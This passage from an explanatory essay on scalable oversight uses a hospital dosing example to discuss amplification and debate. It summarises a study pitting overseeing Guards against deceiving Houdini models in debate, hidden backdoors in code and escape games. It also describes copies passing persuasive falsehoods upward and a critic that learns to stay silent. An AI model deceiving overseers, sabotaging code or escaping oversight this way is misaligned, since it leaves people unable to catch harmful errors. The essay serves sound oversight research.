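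A very large group also gives persuasive falsehoods more chances to spread. Wentworth imagined a copy far down the tree that ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each copy passes it up. If one copy in a million did this in a tree of 1.1 billion, there would be about 1,100 such messages, and the most persuasive would tend to reach the top, true or not. He thought copies of himself would watch for this, and he would be much more optimistic if they could run experiments.

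Wentworth agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he doubted a method that needs nearly every problem to be divisible, because a single indivisible part can spoil the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) looks for rules that predict the best arrangement of agents from measurable features of a task, such as how far it can be divided and how much each step depends on earlier ones. A hospital could use such rules to decide which work to give to many copies and which to leave to one.

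### Judgment that small pieces leave out

Wei Dai worried that the skill of being helpful is lost when work is split into small pieces. When he tries to help someone, he said, he forms a picture of the person, uses it to work out what they mean, and looks for a way to help that respects their request and their values and leaves them in control. He couldn't explain most of the knowledge this takes, so he couldn't break it into questions for copies that see only fragments.

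Such copies might not even notice that a request is ambiguous. Suppose a doctor writes "hold the evening dose". In a hospital this usually means not to give it. A copy that saw only those words might keep the dose ready at the bedside, and it wouldn't ask for clarification because it wouldn't know the phrase had another meaning.

Dai also asked what amplification would contribute if the copies had to get their real understanding from outside sources. Christiano answered that amplification was the most plausible way he knew to learn what people want while keeping the process understandable to them.

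His main reply is that a system can make mistakes and still improve if it accepts correction. That is a good reply for work that someone can correct later, but it is less reassuring if the patient has already received the dose or the user never notices the mistake.

### A mistake that survives reflection

Now suppose the pharmacist is wrong about how quickly newborns clear a certain drug from the blood. In older children, half of it disappears every 4 hours, and they get a dose every 8 hours. She believes newborns clear it at the same rate, but they take 12 hours to clear half.

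If each dose adds 1 unit to the level in the blood and a fraction f remains when the next dose arrives, the peak level settles at 1 / (1 − f). In an older child, 25% remains after 8 hours, so the peak is 1.33 units. In a newborn, 63% remains, so the peak is 2.70 units, about twice what the pharmacist expects. Giving newborns a dose every 24 hours would bring their peak back to 1.33.

An AI proposer, Alice, writes code with the correct 24-hour schedule. Bob objects that newborns will go too long without the drug. The pharmacist and every copy of her agree with Bob, so Alice loses. After enough training, Alice proposes the 8-hour schedule, and Bob says nothing because he would now lose if he objected.

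Argument can correct this belief if she holds it only because she has never looked into it. Alice could show her a study, and she might change her mind. But her other beliefs may keep her from correcting the mistake. Suppose she is convinced that high readings in newborns occur because nurses take blood too soon after a dose. She will explain away every reading that Alice cites, even after a month of careful thought. The process aims to find out what she would conclude on reflection, so it works as intended when it recommends the 8-hour schedule.

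A critic model from another company may know the right figure, because different models share only some of their errors. But the pharmacist still decides whether to believe the critic. To expose the mistake, the hospital needs evidence that she doesn't interpret alone. It could measure drug levels in newborns at recorded times and have her agree beforehand which results would prove her wrong. It could also let a specialist in newborn medicine decide the dispute.

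Questions of value are harder, because there may be nothing to measure. Armstrong noted that people's preferences conflict, and that an overseer may settle a conflict in favor of whichever value she happens to remember. If the pharmacist wants a patient to be free of pain and also fully awake, copies of her can help her see the conflict, but they can't tell her the right balance if she has never had one.

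### Overseeing a stronger system

These objections leave open how quickly oversight fails as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this with four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In each game, a Guard represents the overseer and plays against a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning. A player G points behind wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(G/400)). That is 50% for equal players, 24% for a player 200 points behind, and 9.1% for one 400 points behind.

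Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game. A 400-point gap in general ability doesn't always give the weaker model a 9.1% chance of winning a particular game, because general ability may help one role more than the other. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly better debaters. In Backdoor Code, where the Houdini hides a fault in a program, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models produced more sabotaged programs that worked. The faults in those programs were no harder to detect.

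Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, and the final Houdini is 400 points stronger than the first Guard. Their formula gives these chances of success:

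| Who has the advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guard, by 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| Neither | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |

More steps help only if the game already favours the Guard, and even then too many steps do harm. This result quantifies the trade-off between making a few large improvements and making many small ones.

For the four real games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a 400-point gap with the best number of steps:

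| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AI models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify and vote out a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Even the best figure, the one for Debate, is poor, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. A random Guard would almost never win the other games, so their lower figures don't show that Debate is the best method of oversight.

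Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest. Their estimates assume that the steps don't affect each other, that the trends continue for stronger models, and that a model which passes one step can be trusted to oversee the next. They made all steps the same size, but steps of different sizes might work better. The Houdinis were models such as GPT-4o that followed instructions to deceive, and models trained to deceive might be harder to catch. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the debaters could not collude.

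The exact percentages therefore don't predict how the hospital's critics would perform, but the method of measuring how quickly the attacker and the overseer each improve on the actual task still applies. The chance of at least one failure also grows with each new system. If each system has an independent 10% chance of escaping oversight, the hospital is more likely than not to have had a failure after seven systems.

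### Testing whether a task is out of reach

The hospital can start with old cases whose outcomes it now knows but its pharmacist does not. It runs the process on them several times, doubling the time allowed and the number of copies with each run. If accuracy rises from 80% to 88% and then 93%, more effort is helping. If it stays at 80%, the process probably can't solve the remaining cases. The pharmacist can then spend a month working alone on some of the failed cases. If she gets them right, the problem lies in dividing the work. If she is still wrong and just as confident, more copies of her won't help.

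Ajeya Cotra proposed a related test called sandwiching, in which people who lack the expertise for a task attempt it with an AI model's help and are graded against experts' answers. At the hospital, pharmacists with no training in newborn medicine could use the critics to review doses that specialists have already checked. Wentworth predicted that such teams would usually do worse than the experts, but the test works whether or not he is right.

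To find out whether the pieces are too small, the hospital can show each piece alone to one copy and with the full case to another. If the two copies disagree on 15 of 100 pieces, while repeated runs under the same conditions disagree on only two, the missing context is changing the answers. The hospital should also compare the whole group's final work with a single agent's, as Shen and colleagues did, because the whole can break a rule even when every piece passes.

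A second overseer with different training can reveal mistakes that the first would never notice. Suppose the newborn specialist and the pharmacist each run the complete process on the same yes-or-no questions and still disagree on 6% after hearing every argument. One of them is wrong on each of those, so at least one has an error rate of 3% or more. Agreement is less informative, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

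Finally, the hospital can have increasingly capable models hide faults in code, and record how many its critics and pharmacist catch. If they catch 90% of the faults from one model, 70% from the next and 40% from a third, the process shouldn't be the only safeguard against any model as capable as the third. Some tasks have no known outcomes, no second expert and no realistic faults to plant, and the hospital should treat these as beyond what the process can judge until it finds a way to check at least some of the answers.
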